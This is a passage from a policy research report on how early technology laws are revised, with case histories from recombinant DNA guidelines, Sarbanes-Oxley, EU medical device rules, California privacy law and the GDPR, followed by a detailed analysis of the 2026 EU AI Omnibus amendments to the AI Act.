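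The AI Act and Colorado's law both changed earlier than most laws in the European sample. At the average hazard, about 11% of laws would have changed by 18 months and 15% by 24 months. Both intervals fall within or just before the 20 to 30 months when Brenner and Fazekas found the risk begins to drop, so the timing is not extraordinary. Colorado's repeal is more unusual, because Ragusa's landmark laws faced a lower risk of repeal at two years than at ten, and he counted the loss of even one provision as a repeal, whereas Colorado replaced the whole act.

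New York amended its law after 98 days, which would look extreme in any of these datasets. But the amendment carried out a deal made before the law was signed, so it makes more sense to treat the amended text as the original law and measure its lifetime from the amendment. Counted this way, the law has not yet been revised, and its lifetime is censored, meaning that only a minimum is known.

The studies cannot show whether a long delay before a law applies makes revision more likely, because Ragusa measures time from enactment, and Brenner and Fazekas measure it from publication. They therefore do not distinguish a law that applied the next day from one that applied two years later. To test for an effect, a researcher would have to add the date of application for every law in the sample and compare laws of the same age.

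Early revision may also discourage the compliance spending that could protect a law. According to the Grantome summary, rational firms will not spend money on compliance if they expect a law to change soon. A firm that saw Colorado postpone its act in 2025 had good reason to wait before preparing for the new date.

Selection is a more serious problem for any claim about AI laws as a group. These three attracted attention partly because they changed. If legislatures had passed 20 comparable laws, each with a 15% chance of revision within two years, the expected number of revisions would be three. A proper sample would include every AI statute from the same period and treat the unamended ones as censored. That sample would still be small. If three laws out of ten changed within two years, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 7% to 65%. The interval would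 need to be wider if the cases were connected, for example because the same companies lobbied against several laws at once or one legislature copied another's delay.

A larger sample would still leave open what counts as a revision. In Brenner and Fazekas's data, a corrected typing error and a complete rewrite each appear to count as one modification. Counting only major revisions, as Borghetto and Mäder did, avoids this, but someone must judge which revisions are major. Survival analysis can also follow individual duties and treat each form of revision as a separate event. If the event is repeal, the lifetime of Colorado's duty of care is complete, while the lifetimes of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems are still censored because those duties have been postponed rather than repealed.

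## Case histories of earlier technology and risk rules

Survival statistics show when laws change. Case histories can help explain why, but they cover only a few laws. Each case history should distinguish between three possible explanations. New evidence may have shown that a rule was wrong. The infrastructure needed to carry out a duty, such as auditors or technical standards, may not have been ready. Or the people burdened by the rule may have pressed for relief.

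| Rules | Final text | First formal change in force | Interval | Had the duty already applied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US guidelines on recombinant DNA | June 1976 | January 1979 | 30 months | Yes |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 404(b) | July 2002 | February 2004, by agency rule; July 2010, by statute | 19 months; 8 years | Only to larger companies, and only by the second change |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | April 2017 | April 2020 | 36 months | No |
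| California Consumer Privacy Act | June 2018 | September 2018 | 87 days | No |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | April 2016 | None when the Commission proposed to reopen it in November 2025, apart from corrected drafting errors | Over 9 years | Yes |

Four of these five are well known partly because somebody changed them, and choosing cases this way can mislead researchers about why laws are revised, as well as how often. Suppose 20 of 100 technology laws are revised early, and half of the revised laws and half of the others had a shortage of inspectors. The shortage makes no difference, since a fifth of the laws are revised with or without it. But a researcher looking only at five revised laws would probably find two or three with a shortage, and might conclude that it caused the revisions.

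Including laws that lasted, such as the GDPR and Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, partly remedies this problem. The Illinois act lets people sue companies that collect their fingerprints or face scans without consent. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case under it, yet the legislature did not amend the act until August 2024, when it limited damages to one award per person instead of one per scan. Comparing duties within a single law also helps, because those that changed and those that did not were subject to the same politicians and the same economy.

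### The recombinant DNA guidelines

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1972 Paul Berg's group at Stanford joined DNA from a virus that can cause cancer to DNA from the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Berg gave up the next step, putting the result into living bacteria, after another scientist raised concerns, according to *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study written with AI risk in mind. Biologists then paused some experiments. In February 1975, at a conference in Asilomar, California, they agreed on principles for resuming them.

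The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of the research, turned the principles into guidelines on 23 June 1976. These prohibited some experiments and assigned the rest to laboratories at four levels of containment. The levels ranged from ordinary rooms for harmless organisms to airlocks and protective clothing for dangerous ones, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. The guidelines were not law. According to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a report to Congress, NIH could withhold money from scientists who ignored them, other federal agencies adopted them for their own grants, and most companies chose to comply.

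The first revision of NIH's 1976 recombinant DNA guidelines took effect on 2 January 1979, long after the agency knew it was necessary. Donald Fredrickson, then NIH's director, admitted that within six months the guidelines clearly needed revision. He explains in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the molecular biologists who drafted them had consulted too few experts on infection, who understood how unlikely it was that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, could cause an epidemic. NIH had said in the 1976 text that it would revise the guidelines often, but it had set no procedure for doing so. The agency spent two years on hearings, an environmental impact statement, clearance by its parent department and two lawsuits, one of which tried to block a study intended to measure the risk.

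The 1979 version of the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA research exempted many experiments and lowered containment requirements for others. It also required further changes to be published as proposals at least 30 days before an advisory committee meeting and debated in public before the NIH director made a decision. New versions followed in January 1980, November 1980, July 1981 and April 1982. The January 1980 version relaxed containment for some work with E. coli K-12, the bacterial strain used in about 80% of all studies, and let many researchers notify a committee at their own institution instead of NIH. By July 1981, work with K-12 was exempt.

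The obligation to follow the guidelines survived. In April 1981 two biologists, David Baltimore and Allan Campbell, proposed turning them into a voluntary code with no penalties. After months of competing drafts, the committee voted 17 to 3 in February 1982 for a version that kept the guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding and still required prior review of certain experiments.

Officials also strengthened some parts of the guidelines. The 1979 revision brought outsiders onto the committee, and Johnson counts six non-biologists among its 14 new members. Fredrickson accepted them with reservations but, according to the National Library of Medicine, later decided they had calmed the politics. In 2024, NIH added requirements for contained research on gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population (NIH, 2024). The guidelines may soon stop being a separate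 document. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* sets out a draft, released on 19 August 2026, that would replace them with a policy covering research on biohazards generally. Comments on the draft closed on 19 October.

Evidence explains much of this history. The largest relaxations concerned one organism and followed a 1977 scientific workshop on it, after years of experiments had produced no harmful effects. In her essay *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (2016), the historian Susan Wright rejects the idea that policy simply followed the science, since a good deal of uncertainty remained when the controls were relaxed. Pressure from scientists also played a part. They wanted to get on with their experiments, and their societies lobbied Congress against the stricter bills. All twelve bills introduced between 1976 and 1979 failed.

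The recombinant DNA case strongly resembles frontier AI at the start, when the people building the technology warned of harms that nobody had yet observed. The resemblance weakens later. E. coli K-12 was the same organism in 1981 as in 1976, so regulators learned more about it with each uneventful year. They can learn less about a new AI model from its predecessor's record of safe use, because the new model may be able to do things the earlier one could not. NIH also funded most of the research it regulated, and no government has that leverage over the largest AI developers.

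### The auditor's attestation in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. Section 404(a) requires a listed company's managers to assess its internal controls, meaning the checks that keep errors and fraud out of its accounts. Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to attest to the assessment.

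The act let the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial markets regulator, set the start date. After one short postponement, larger companies had to comply for financial years ending on or after 15 November 2004. The SEC postponed the date six times for companies with less than $75 million of shares held by outside investors.

| SEC decision | Attestation starts for small companies with years ending on or after | Main reason |
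|---|---|---|
| June 2003 | 15 April 2005 | Original date |
| February 2004 | 15 July 2005 | Auditing standard unfinished |
| March 2005 | 15 July 2006 | Guidance for small companies unfinished |
| September 2005 | 15 July 2007 | Same |
| December 2006 | 15 December 2008 | New guidance and a new auditing standard on the way |
| June 2008 | 15 December 2009 | Study of costs under way |
| October 2009 | 15 June 2010 | Time to prepare after the study |

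When the SEC granted the last of these extensions, its chairman, Mary Schapiro, said there would be no more. Nine months later, Congress permanently exempted the small companies through the Dodd-Frank Act, so no further extension was needed.

Managers of small companies still had their duty under section 404(a), which had applied to them since December 2007. Larger companies still needed an auditor's attestation, although the audit regulator had replaced the attestation standard in 2007 with one that let auditors concentrate on the riskiest controls. Dodd-Frank also strengthened the wider system with cash awards for whistleblowers who report securities fraud.

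The early cost forecasts were poor. In 2003 the SEC estimated that section 404(a) would cost an average company $91,000 a year, excluding the auditor's fee. Two years later Financial Executives International, an association of finance directors, surveyed 217 mostly large companies and put the average first-year cost of the whole section at $4.36 million. A 2009 SEC study found that the average cost for companies subject to both duties fell from $2.87 million to $2.33 million after the 2007 reforms.

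Benefits are harder to measure, since small companies never had to obtain the attestation. Peter Iliev therefore compared companies just above and just below the $75 million line in a 2010 study in the *Journal of Finance*. He found that Section 404 made reported earnings more cautious but on balance reduced the market value of small companies that had to comply. Feng Gao, Joanna Shuang Wu and Jerold Zimmerman found in 2009 that the line led some companies below it to invest less and pay out more cash to shareholders, which kept them small enough to avoid the duty.

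Later evidence was more favourable to the attestation. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2013 that exempt companies corrected their published accounts more often than other companies. Exempt companies differ in other ways, so this does not prove that an attestation would have prevented the errors. Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay estimated in 2017 that exempt companies saved about $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014, but that those that failed to disclose weak controls lost about $719 million in later earnings because they left those weaknesses unfixed. The second figure depends on a model of which companies had hidden weaknesses and is much less certain than the first.

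Missing infrastructure explains the first postponements fairly well, but pressure better explains the exemption, because by 2010 the guidance existed, the new auditing standard was in use and average costs were falling. Congress nonetheless exempted small companies from a duty they had never performed. In 2011 the SEC's staff recommended against exempting the next size of company, those with $75 million to $250 million of shares held by outside investors. But in 2012 Congress exempted most newly listed companies for up to five years, and in 2020 the SEC itself exempted many companies with annual revenue below $100 million.

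The audit requirement in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is the best precedent for outside audits of AI systems, though an imperfect one. Auditors had been checking company accounts for decades before the act passed, whereas AI auditors have few agreed methods. Supporters of the exemption from the requirement won it by arguing on behalf of small companies, so the same argument should help the thousands of firms that use AI to sort job applicants far more than the handful that train frontier models.

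### The EU Medical Device Regulation

In 2010 French inspectors discovered that the manufacturer PIP had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone. The scandal shaped the Medical Device Regulation, which the EU adopted in April 2017. The regulation requires more clinical evidence for risky devices and closer monitoring after sale. Manufacturers of all but the simplest devices must get a certificate from a notified body, an organisation (usually a private firm) that a national government designates to assess products. Devices certified under the old rules needed new certificates. The regulation was to apply from 26 May 2020, and the old certificates were to expire by May 2024.

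The first formal amendment to the EU's Medical Device Regulation came into force on 24 April 2020, 32 days before the regulation was due to apply, and postponed that date by a year because of the Covid-19 pandemic. The EU had made a less conspicuous change in December 2019, with a "correction" that gave some low-risk devices until May 2024 to obtain their first certificate. Many medical software products benefited, because the regulation had moved them into a higher risk class.

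The larger problem was a shortage of notified bodies. Every body that had worked under the old rules had to apply for designation again and pass stricter checks, and by early 2023 fewer than 40 had done so. When the Commission proposed a second extension in January 2023, it reported that manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications for new certificates by October 2022 and that notified bodies had issued 1,990. About 21,400 old certificates were due to expire between the start of 2023 and May 2024, so hospitals could lose devices that nobody had found unsafe.

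The amendment of March 2023 gave manufacturers until the end of 2027 to comply for the highest-risk devices and until the end of 2028 for most others. A manufacturer qualified for the extra time only if it applied to a notified body by May 2024, signed a contract by September 2024, and made no significant change to the device. These conditions addressed a weakness of ordinary delays, which reward firms for waiting to see whether another delay will come.

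The requirements for clinical evidence survived, and so did the duties that manufacturers could perform alone. Since May 2021, manufacturers have had to monitor their devices after sale and report serious incidents under the new rules, even for devices that still rely on old certificates. The duties that depended on scarce assessors were delayed by years. The contrast is informative because both groups of duties faced the same industry and the same lawmakers.

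In 2024 the EU began requiring manufacturers to give, normally, six months' warning before they stop supplying a device if the interruption could seriously harm patients. But in December 2025 the Commission proposed a broader simplification that would, among other things, replace the five-year limit on certificates with periodic reviews. This goes beyond a temporary measure justified by a shortage of assessors, because it would still apply once there were enough notified bodies.

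The certificate figures are strong evidence that infrastructure was the main cause of the 2023 extension. Manufacturers also lobbied for it, but with arguments that patients' groups and health ministries could accept. Evidence about the safety of the devices played little part.

This case is legally the closest of the five to the AI Act, whose rules for high-risk systems use the same combination of notified bodies, technical standards and exemptions for products already on sale. Some medical software falls under both laws. But many AI providers are allowed to assess their own systems, so a shortage of notified bodies should affect them less, although they still need the standards.

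### California's privacy act and its rules on automated decisions

Alastair Mactaggart, a Californian property developer, collected enough signatures in 2018 to put a privacy law to a popular vote. Business groups and legislators preferred a statute that the legislature could amend. The legislature passed the California Consumer Privacy Act on 28 June, the last day on which Mactaggart could withdraw his measure, and the governor signed it the same day. From January 2020, the act let people find out what data larger businesses held about them, have it deleted, and stop its sale.

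California first revised its Consumer Privacy Act on 23 September 2018, 87 days after passing it. The revision delayed enforcement by the attorney general until July 2020 at the latest and clarified that individuals could sue only over data breaches. A second revision in October 2019, also before the act applied, exempted most data about employees and job applicants for a year. The rights to know, delete and stop sales survived both revisions. The first revision came so soon more because legislators had rushed to pass the act than because they had changed their minds.

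Mactaggart took a new initiative, Proposition 24, to the ballot in November 2020, and about 56% of voters approved it. It added rights to correct data and to limit the use of sensitive data, and it created a specialised regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency. It also narrowed the act by raising one of the thresholds for coverage from 50,000 consumers to 100,000. The legislature could amend the law by an ordinary majority, but only in ways that furthered its purpose. The legislature had earlier put an expiry date on the exemption for employee data, which Proposition 24 extended. The exemption lapsed in January 2023 after attempts to prolong it further failed, so the act's coverage grew without a new vote.

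The ballot measure fits Wilson's theory well because one wealthy sponsor, Mactaggart, paid to organise millions of beneficiaries. He took the measure directly to voters, avoiding the committees where companies could have weakened the text.

Proposition 24 also required the new agency to write rules on automated decisions by July 2022, which returned the issue to a forum where companies could negotiate. The agency did not open its formal rulemaking until November 2024. Its draft covered technology that made a decision, replaced a human decision-maker or "substantially facilitated" a human decision. The rules it adopted in July 2025 were much narrower.

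| Subject | Draft of November 2024 | Rules adopted in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | Covers systems that substantially help a person decide | Covers only systems that replace, or substantially replace, the person's decision |
| Advertising | Covers profiling for behavioural advertising | Leaves it out |
| Important decisions, such as hiring and lending | Notice, access to an explanation and a right to opt out, with exceptions | The same basic rights, with exceptions |
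| Start for automated decisions | When the rules take effect | 1 January 2027 |

The draft would have covered software that ranks job applications before a recruiter reads each one, if the ranking was a key factor in the recruiter's choice. The adopted rules do not cover this software if the recruiter understands the ranking, considers other information and has the authority to overrule it. The news organisation CalMatters reported in May 2025 that agency staff expected the changes to cut first-year costs from $834 million to $143 million and exempt about 90% of the businesses the draft would have covered.

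These changes were not technically revisions, because the agency had not yet adopted the rules. A count of amended laws would therefore leave out one of the largest cuts to any American rule on automated decisions.

Pressure was the main reason for the changes. Business groups objected to the cost, and Governor Gavin Newsom warned the agency in April 2025 against harming California's AI industry. The cost estimates were new evidence of a sort, but nobody had experience of the rules in use. Opposition also came from Mactaggart, a privacy advocate on the agency's board, who voted against starting the process with the broad draft because he thought it went beyond the intent of the law.

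The final rules govern many of the same hiring and lending systems as Colorado's law, so the two can be compared almost directly. Other states cannot easily copy the use of a ballot measure. Many do not let citizens propose statutes, and a technical AI law would probably be harder to explain to voters than a right to stop the sale of their data.

### The GDPR

The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation in April 2016, and it applied from May 2018. An organisation must have a legal ground for using personal data, tell people what it does with the data, and let them see, correct and sometimes delete it. Fines can reach 4% of worldwide turnover. Article 22 restricts decisions that a machine makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person.

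For more than nine years, the EU changed none of these duties, though it tended to add to them through separate laws. A regulation in November 2025, for instance, set deadlines for cross-border investigations. The GDPR's durability fits Patashnik's view that laws survive when people invest in them. Firms appointed data protection officers, governments outside Europe copied parts of the text, and campaigners learned to use it. The right to data protection is also in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which no ordinary amendment can override.

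On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the GDPR in its digital omnibus, alongside a separate proposal on the AI Act. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* describes the stated aim as part of a programme to "radically lighten the regulatory load". The most far-reaching proposal concerned the definition of personal data. For example, a hospital might replace patients' names with codes and give the records to a software company, but keep the key. Under the Commission's text, the records might no longer count as personal data in the company's hands if it had no realistic way to identify anyone. Every duty in the GDPR depends on that definition, so narrowing it would narrow them all.

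Member state governments had opposed the new definition since February 2026, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, and the EU's data protection authorities had warned that it would significantly narrow the law. The Council of the EU was expected to settle its position in June, but Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* (2026) by the Czech trade association AAVIT. The Council announced an agreed position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026).

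The position keeps the definition of personal data and adds wording on pseudonymisation, the technique in the hospital example. It would loosen some duties. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) lists simpler handling of excessive requests, lighter information duties in some low-risk situations, exemptions for scientific research and fewer cases in which websites must ask for consent to cookies. The Council would also let developers process sensitive data, such as health information, to build and run AI systems, with safeguards it added to the Commission's version. *AI* (2026), by noyb, an Austrian privacy group that brings cases under the GDPR, nevertheless calls the AI changes "massive loopholes".

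The proposal has not yet changed the GDPR. The Council and the Parliament can begin negotiating only once the Parliament has a position. In July, Tar (2026) reported in *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* that Marina Kaljurand, one of the members drafting that position, opposes a new definition of personal data. The Council also rejects the new definition, so it looks unlikely to pass. The AI provisions are more likely to pass, although the Parliament may insist on stronger safeguards. On 7 December 2026 the Swedish employers' confederation, Svenskt Näringsliv, reported in *Digital Omnibus* that the Parliament's talks had paused because its largest group, the European People's Party, was split. The confederation wants deeper cuts and is not neutral, but a pause would explain why the Parliament still had no position more than a year after the proposal.

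Pressure seems to have done more than evidence to reopen the GDPR. The Commission made its proposal without a full impact assessment, according to Turki (2026) in netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus*. The article also describes a trade union institute's study warning that workers would lose data rights, which Uber drivers have used to defend their rights at work. Agence Europe's *Omnibus simplification package marks start of long battle over EU's digital framework* reports accusations that the Commission had given in to the Trump administration and large technology companies, while CCIA Europe, a lobby group for companies such as Google and Amazon, wanted an even broader review. These accusations don't establish why the Commission acted. Circumstances had also changed, since lawmakers wrote the GDPR before companies began training large language models on personal data from across the internet,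 and how it applies to that practice remains disputed.

People who make their living from a law may still want it changed. Agence Europe quotes the International Association of Privacy Professionals, whose members include many of the people companies hired to comply with the GDPR, as saying that the package answered "long-standing demands from the sector". Compliance officers can want clearer or lighter rules without wanting the law repealed, and none of the main proposals would remove the basic rights to see, correct and delete data.

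The GDPR covers much of the data that AI companies use, and the Commission proposed amending it and the AI Act on the same day, so the political setting was nearly identical. The GDPR's duties were older, though. By then, authorities had been enforcing the law for seven and a half years, and individuals, firms and courts had come to rely on it, while no provider had yet had to comply with the AI Act's high-risk duties.

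## What changed in the EU AI Act

Unlike the proposal on the GDPR, the AI Omnibus became law quickly, and was in force just over eight months after the Commission proposed it in November 2025. Its negotiators had to reach agreement before 2 August 2026, when the first high-risk duties were due to start, or it would have been too late to delay them.

The Parliament adopted its first amendments on 26 March 2026. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the Parliament and the Council had expected to agree in late April, but disagreed about products that EU safety law already covers. They reached a provisional deal on 7 May. On 16 June the Parliament approved the final text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release. The Council completed the adoption by approving the text on 29 June. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian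 regulator AKOS, gives the adoption date as 8 July, which the European Union's legal database records as the date of signature.

More than a quarter of participating members abstained. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position of the digital rights network EDRi, Amnesty International and seven other groups, had urged members to reject the text. Some who abstained may have disliked it but still preferred it to letting the duties start in August with most of the technical standards unfinished.

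### Three versions of the text

The high-risk duties start on one date for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the act and on another for products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as toys, lifts and medical devices.

| Subject | 2024 act | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | AI Omnibus, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties for sensitive uses (Annex III) | Start on 2 August 2026 | Start when support tools are ready, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | Start on 2 December 2027 |
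| High-risk duties for products (Annex I) | Start on 2 August 2027 | Start when support tools are ready, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | Start on 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of synthetic content by systems already on sale (Article 50) | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 February 2027 | From 2 December 2026 |
| Public registration of systems that providers exempt from the high-risk class (Article 49) | Required | Abolished | Required, with less information |
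| Staff's understanding of AI (Article 4) | Firms take measures to ensure it, as best they can | The Commission and governments encourage it | Firms take measures to support it |
| "Safety component" (Article 3) | Broad definition | No change | Narrower definition |
| Machinery (Annex I) | High-risk duties apply directly | No change | Machinery law takes over |
| Sexual deepfakes and child abuse material (Article 5) | No specific ban | No change | Banned from 2 December 2026 |
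| AI Office's supervision of AI systems (Article 75) | Covers some systems | Exclusive, and covers more systems | Exclusive, and covers more systems, with exceptions |

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) included a movable deadline, an end to the registration duty, the transfer of the literacy duty to governments and a longer grace period for marking. The Commission got none of these changes, and the final text is stricter than the proposal on the last three.

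The Parliament and the Council also made changes that the Commission had not requested. They added the two bans, but they also narrowed the definition of a safety component and removed machinery from the direct scope of the high-risk duties. For machinery, the Commission had planned only guidelines on how the AI Act and the machinery law fit together. The cuts to the 2024 text therefore came from the lawmakers as well as the Commission.

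### Later start dates

The main delay is 16 months for sensitive uses and 12 for products, according to the dates in the European Union's official text. Some published accounts give different figures. EDRi gives 15 months, and the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo gives 17 in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026).

Under the Commission's proposal, the duties for sensitive uses would have started six months after the Commission decided that standards or other support tools were available, and those for products twelve months after. If it had made that decision in October 2026, a company selling software to sort job applications would have had to comply from April 2027. Lewis Silkin's *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025) put the longest possible delay at 16 months.

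*AI Act Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) reported in February that some members of the Parliament resisted giving the Commission this control over the timetable. The final law instead fixes the dates at the latest ones the proposal allowed. Firms gained certainty without giving anything up, since the duties can no longer start early if the standards are finished early.

The AI Omnibus gives firms extra time without requiring anything in return. By contrast, the EU's 2023 extension for medical device manufacturers covered only those that applied to an assessor by a set date. Under the Omnibus, providers can leave their preparations until late 2027. They also have an incentive to launch products before the deadline, because a system already on sale stays exempt until its design changes significantly. EDRi criticises this incentive.

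The delay for marking is much shorter. Article 50 requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Inside Privacy's *Digital Omnibus Package Series* describes the Commission's request for a grace period until February 2027. Lawmakers allowed four months instead of six, until 2 December 2026, and only for systems on the market before 2 August 2026. An image generator launched that September had to mark its images from the first day.

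### Did missing standards force the delay?

A harmonised standard turns a legal requirement into steps a firm can follow. For example, the AI Act requires the data used to train a high-risk system to be sufficiently representative. A standard could explain how to check whether a set of past job applications includes enough older workers. Once the Commission lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a firm following it meets the requirements it covers.

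The Commission requested the standards in 2023 from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, with a deadline of April 2025. They missed it, and according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the Commission sought more time in November 2025 because the standards were unfinished. The schedule was optimistic from the start because the request came a year before the act had its final wording and the experts who write standards have to reach consensus. Another difficulty, according to Raposo, is that the standards must work in fields as different as healthcare and law enforcement, and a rule that is practical in one may mean little in another.

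Firms can comply without a standard by showing in other ways that they meet the requirements. How much a missing standard matters depends on who has to check the system.

| Example | Who checks it | Effect of missing standards |
|---|---|---|
| Software that sorts job applications | The provider | The provider can still comply, at greater cost and with less certainty |
| Remote face recognition | The provider, if it follows the standards; otherwise an outside assessor | The provider needs an outside assessor |
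| Toy with an AI safety component | In some cases the manufacturer, if it follows standards covering all the requirements; otherwise an outside assessor | The manufacturer needs an outside assessor |

Outside assessors were also in short supply, because many governments missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that approve assessors, as Hanane Taidi says in Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025). Taidi directs TIC Council, which represents the assessment companies and so has an interest in the matter. But the official text of the AI Omnibus also lists the late naming of national authorities as a reason for the delay.

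The lack of standards came close to preventing providers of face recognition from complying. Without a standard, they needed an outside assessor, and in a country without the necessary authority, nobody could approve one. The argument that providers could not comply is weaker for hiring software, credit scoring and exam marking, where they assess their own systems. For these, the missing standards meant expense and uncertainty, and the AI Omnibus itself refers to higher costs rather than to duties that nobody could perform.

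The Commission was also partly responsible for the problem. The 2024 act let it write "common specifications" as its own substitute for missing standards, and required it to publish guidelines by February 2026 on which systems count as high-risk. It had issued neither by that date. EDRi argues that better guidance and more staff for the authorities would have been the right response.

Lawmakers could have postponed the duties only for products and biometric systems, such as face recognition, and let the rest start on time. One could reasonably object that small firms would have paid for compliance work that they might have had to repeat once the standards arrived, and that authorities in different countries might have read the same requirement differently. Some countries had no authority for firms to consult. The missing standards explain some delay well, but are less convincing as a reason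 for postponing the duties for every sensitive use by the full 16 months. They do not explain the changes to definitions, registration or staff training.

The standards and support tools could be late again. Only one standard was finished with 14 months left before the first new deadline. The AI Omnibus requires the Commission to have the support tools ready "in due time" but sets no consequence if the Commission doesn't. In the United States, repeated postponements of the Sarbanes-Oxley audit requirement for small companies ended in a permanent exemption.

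### Fewer systems under the high-risk duties

Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the act shows that the old definition of "safety component" remains in full, with new text added after it. Under that definition, a part of a product is a safety component if it has a safety function, or if its failure would endanger people or property. The new text limits "safety function" to parts intended to prevent or reduce such dangers. A new clause in Article 6 excludes software used only for purposes unrelated to safety, such as convenience, efficiency or quality control. The next clause overrides that exclusion if a failure would endanger health and safety.

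In a lift, for example, the definition covers software that detects a person in the doorway. It also covers software that varies the motor's speed to save electricity, if an error could make the lift drop too fast. It does not cover software that decides which floor to serve first, since a mistake would only cause a delay.

EDRi fears that providers will describe risky systems as tools for efficiency. The override makes this difficult to justify legally, so the legal narrowing is modest. But the provider makes the first decision about its own product, so the practical effect will depend largely on how often authorities check.

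Under another clause, an AI component no longer counts as high-risk just because its product needs an outside assessment for something like radio interference.

The change for machinery is larger. The Commission must add requirements to the machinery law that reflect the AI Act's core requirements for high-risk systems and its rules on quality management, stored logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. This list leaves out the AI Act's duties for deployers, including an employer's duty to tell workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace. A factory that installs a robot arm with an AI collision detector will no longer have that duty under the AI Act, though employment law may require something similar.

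EDRi also warns that machinery law is not designed to address bias or worker monitoring. The risk is probably smaller than the group suggests, because Annex III separately covers systems that monitor workers' performance or assign tasks based on their behaviour, and the AI Omnibus did not shorten that list.

A less noticed but possibly more important clause requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where product laws already provide equal or better protection. The Commission may limit the matching AI Act requirements in those cases, but only if the overall level of protection is not reduced. It is not yet clear how much this will narrow the act, because the Commission still has to write the details.

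### Less demanding duties

The AI literacy duty was less strict in 2024 than many summaries suggest, since firms only had to take measures to ensure "to their best extent" that staff understood AI well enough. Firms must now take measures to support the development of that understanding, and the new text adds that they need not guarantee any particular level. Suppose a bank gives employees a one-hour course on its credit-scoring system. An authority could previously have asked whether they knew enough afterwards, but it would now have to ask whether the course was a suitable measure, which is easier for the bank to answer.

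The AI literacy duty had applied for 540 days when the AI Omnibus changed it. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent online guide, therefore wrongly states that nothing already in force was rolled back. The Commission had wanted to go further and remove firms' general literacy duty.

Providers must still register Annex III systems that they decide are not high-risk, but the AI Omnibus reduces what they must disclose. A provider may decide this because, for example, the system performs only a narrow procedural task. The 2024 act required the provider to enter nine items about such a system in a public EU database. The Omnibus deletes the summary of the provider's reasons and the list of countries where the system is on sale, but the provider must still name the legal condition it relies on. For software that files job applications by date, the public could see that the provider claims the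 exemption for narrow tasks, but not why it thinks the exemption applies. National authorities can still request the full assessment. EDRi points out that under the Commission's proposal to remove this registration requirement, they might not have known the assessment existed.

The act now also gives some larger companies reliefs that the 2024 version reserved for small ones. A new category, small mid-caps, covers firms that are too large to count as small businesses but have fewer than 750 employees and, according to EDRi, annual turnover below €150 million. These firms may use a simplified form for technical documents. For most breaches, ordinary companies face a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small mid-caps, the maximum is now whichever is lower, so it falls from €15 million to €3 million for a firm with a turnover of €100 million. This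 change does not apply to fines for prohibited practices.

EDRi objects that a company's size is a poor guide to the danger of its products. A firm with 600 employees can sell surveillance software to every police force in a country. The AI Omnibus partly addresses this objection, since smaller providers must still meet the same level of protection and only the paperwork and the maximum fine change. However, a lower maximum fine weakens the incentive to comply.

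The act still requires public bodies and certain private firms, including banks that score borrowers, to carry out an impact assessment of how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they use it. They may now refer to or copy from the data protection assessment that the GDPR requires, where it already covers the same point. EDRi welcomed the decision to keep this duty but worries that some organisations will only copy the data protection assessment, which would miss harms that have little to do with personal data, such as a welfare system that leaves people no practical way to challenge a decision.

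Equality bodies and similar agencies must now take the extra step of requesting documents under the act through the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules. But the authority must obtain missing documents from the firm where necessary, and the agencies keep any power they have under other laws to ask the firm directly.

More firms may also use sensitive personal data to look for bias. To find out whether a hiring system rejects one ethnic group more often, a firm has to know the applicants' ethnicity. The 2024 act allowed such use only by providers of high-risk systems. The AI Omnibus extends the permission to firms that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models, if the processing is strictly necessary and they later delete the data. The data protection authorities' opinion on the Commission's proposal supported simpler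 rules but warned against lowering the protection of personal data (summarised in Abreu Advogados, 2026). This change is hard to classify as weakening or strengthening the act, because it loosens a privacy safeguard to help detect discrimination.

### New bans and a stronger supervisor

The two bans cover AI systems that generate or alter realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Spain proposed a new prohibition during the Council's negotiations. In comments published by the Council of the EU (2026), Belgium supported the aim but did not want the prohibition to delay the rest of the package. The lawmakers justified the bans by pointing to the spread of "nudification" apps since 2024. This fits Birkland's theory that visible harm leads to stricter rules in that area.

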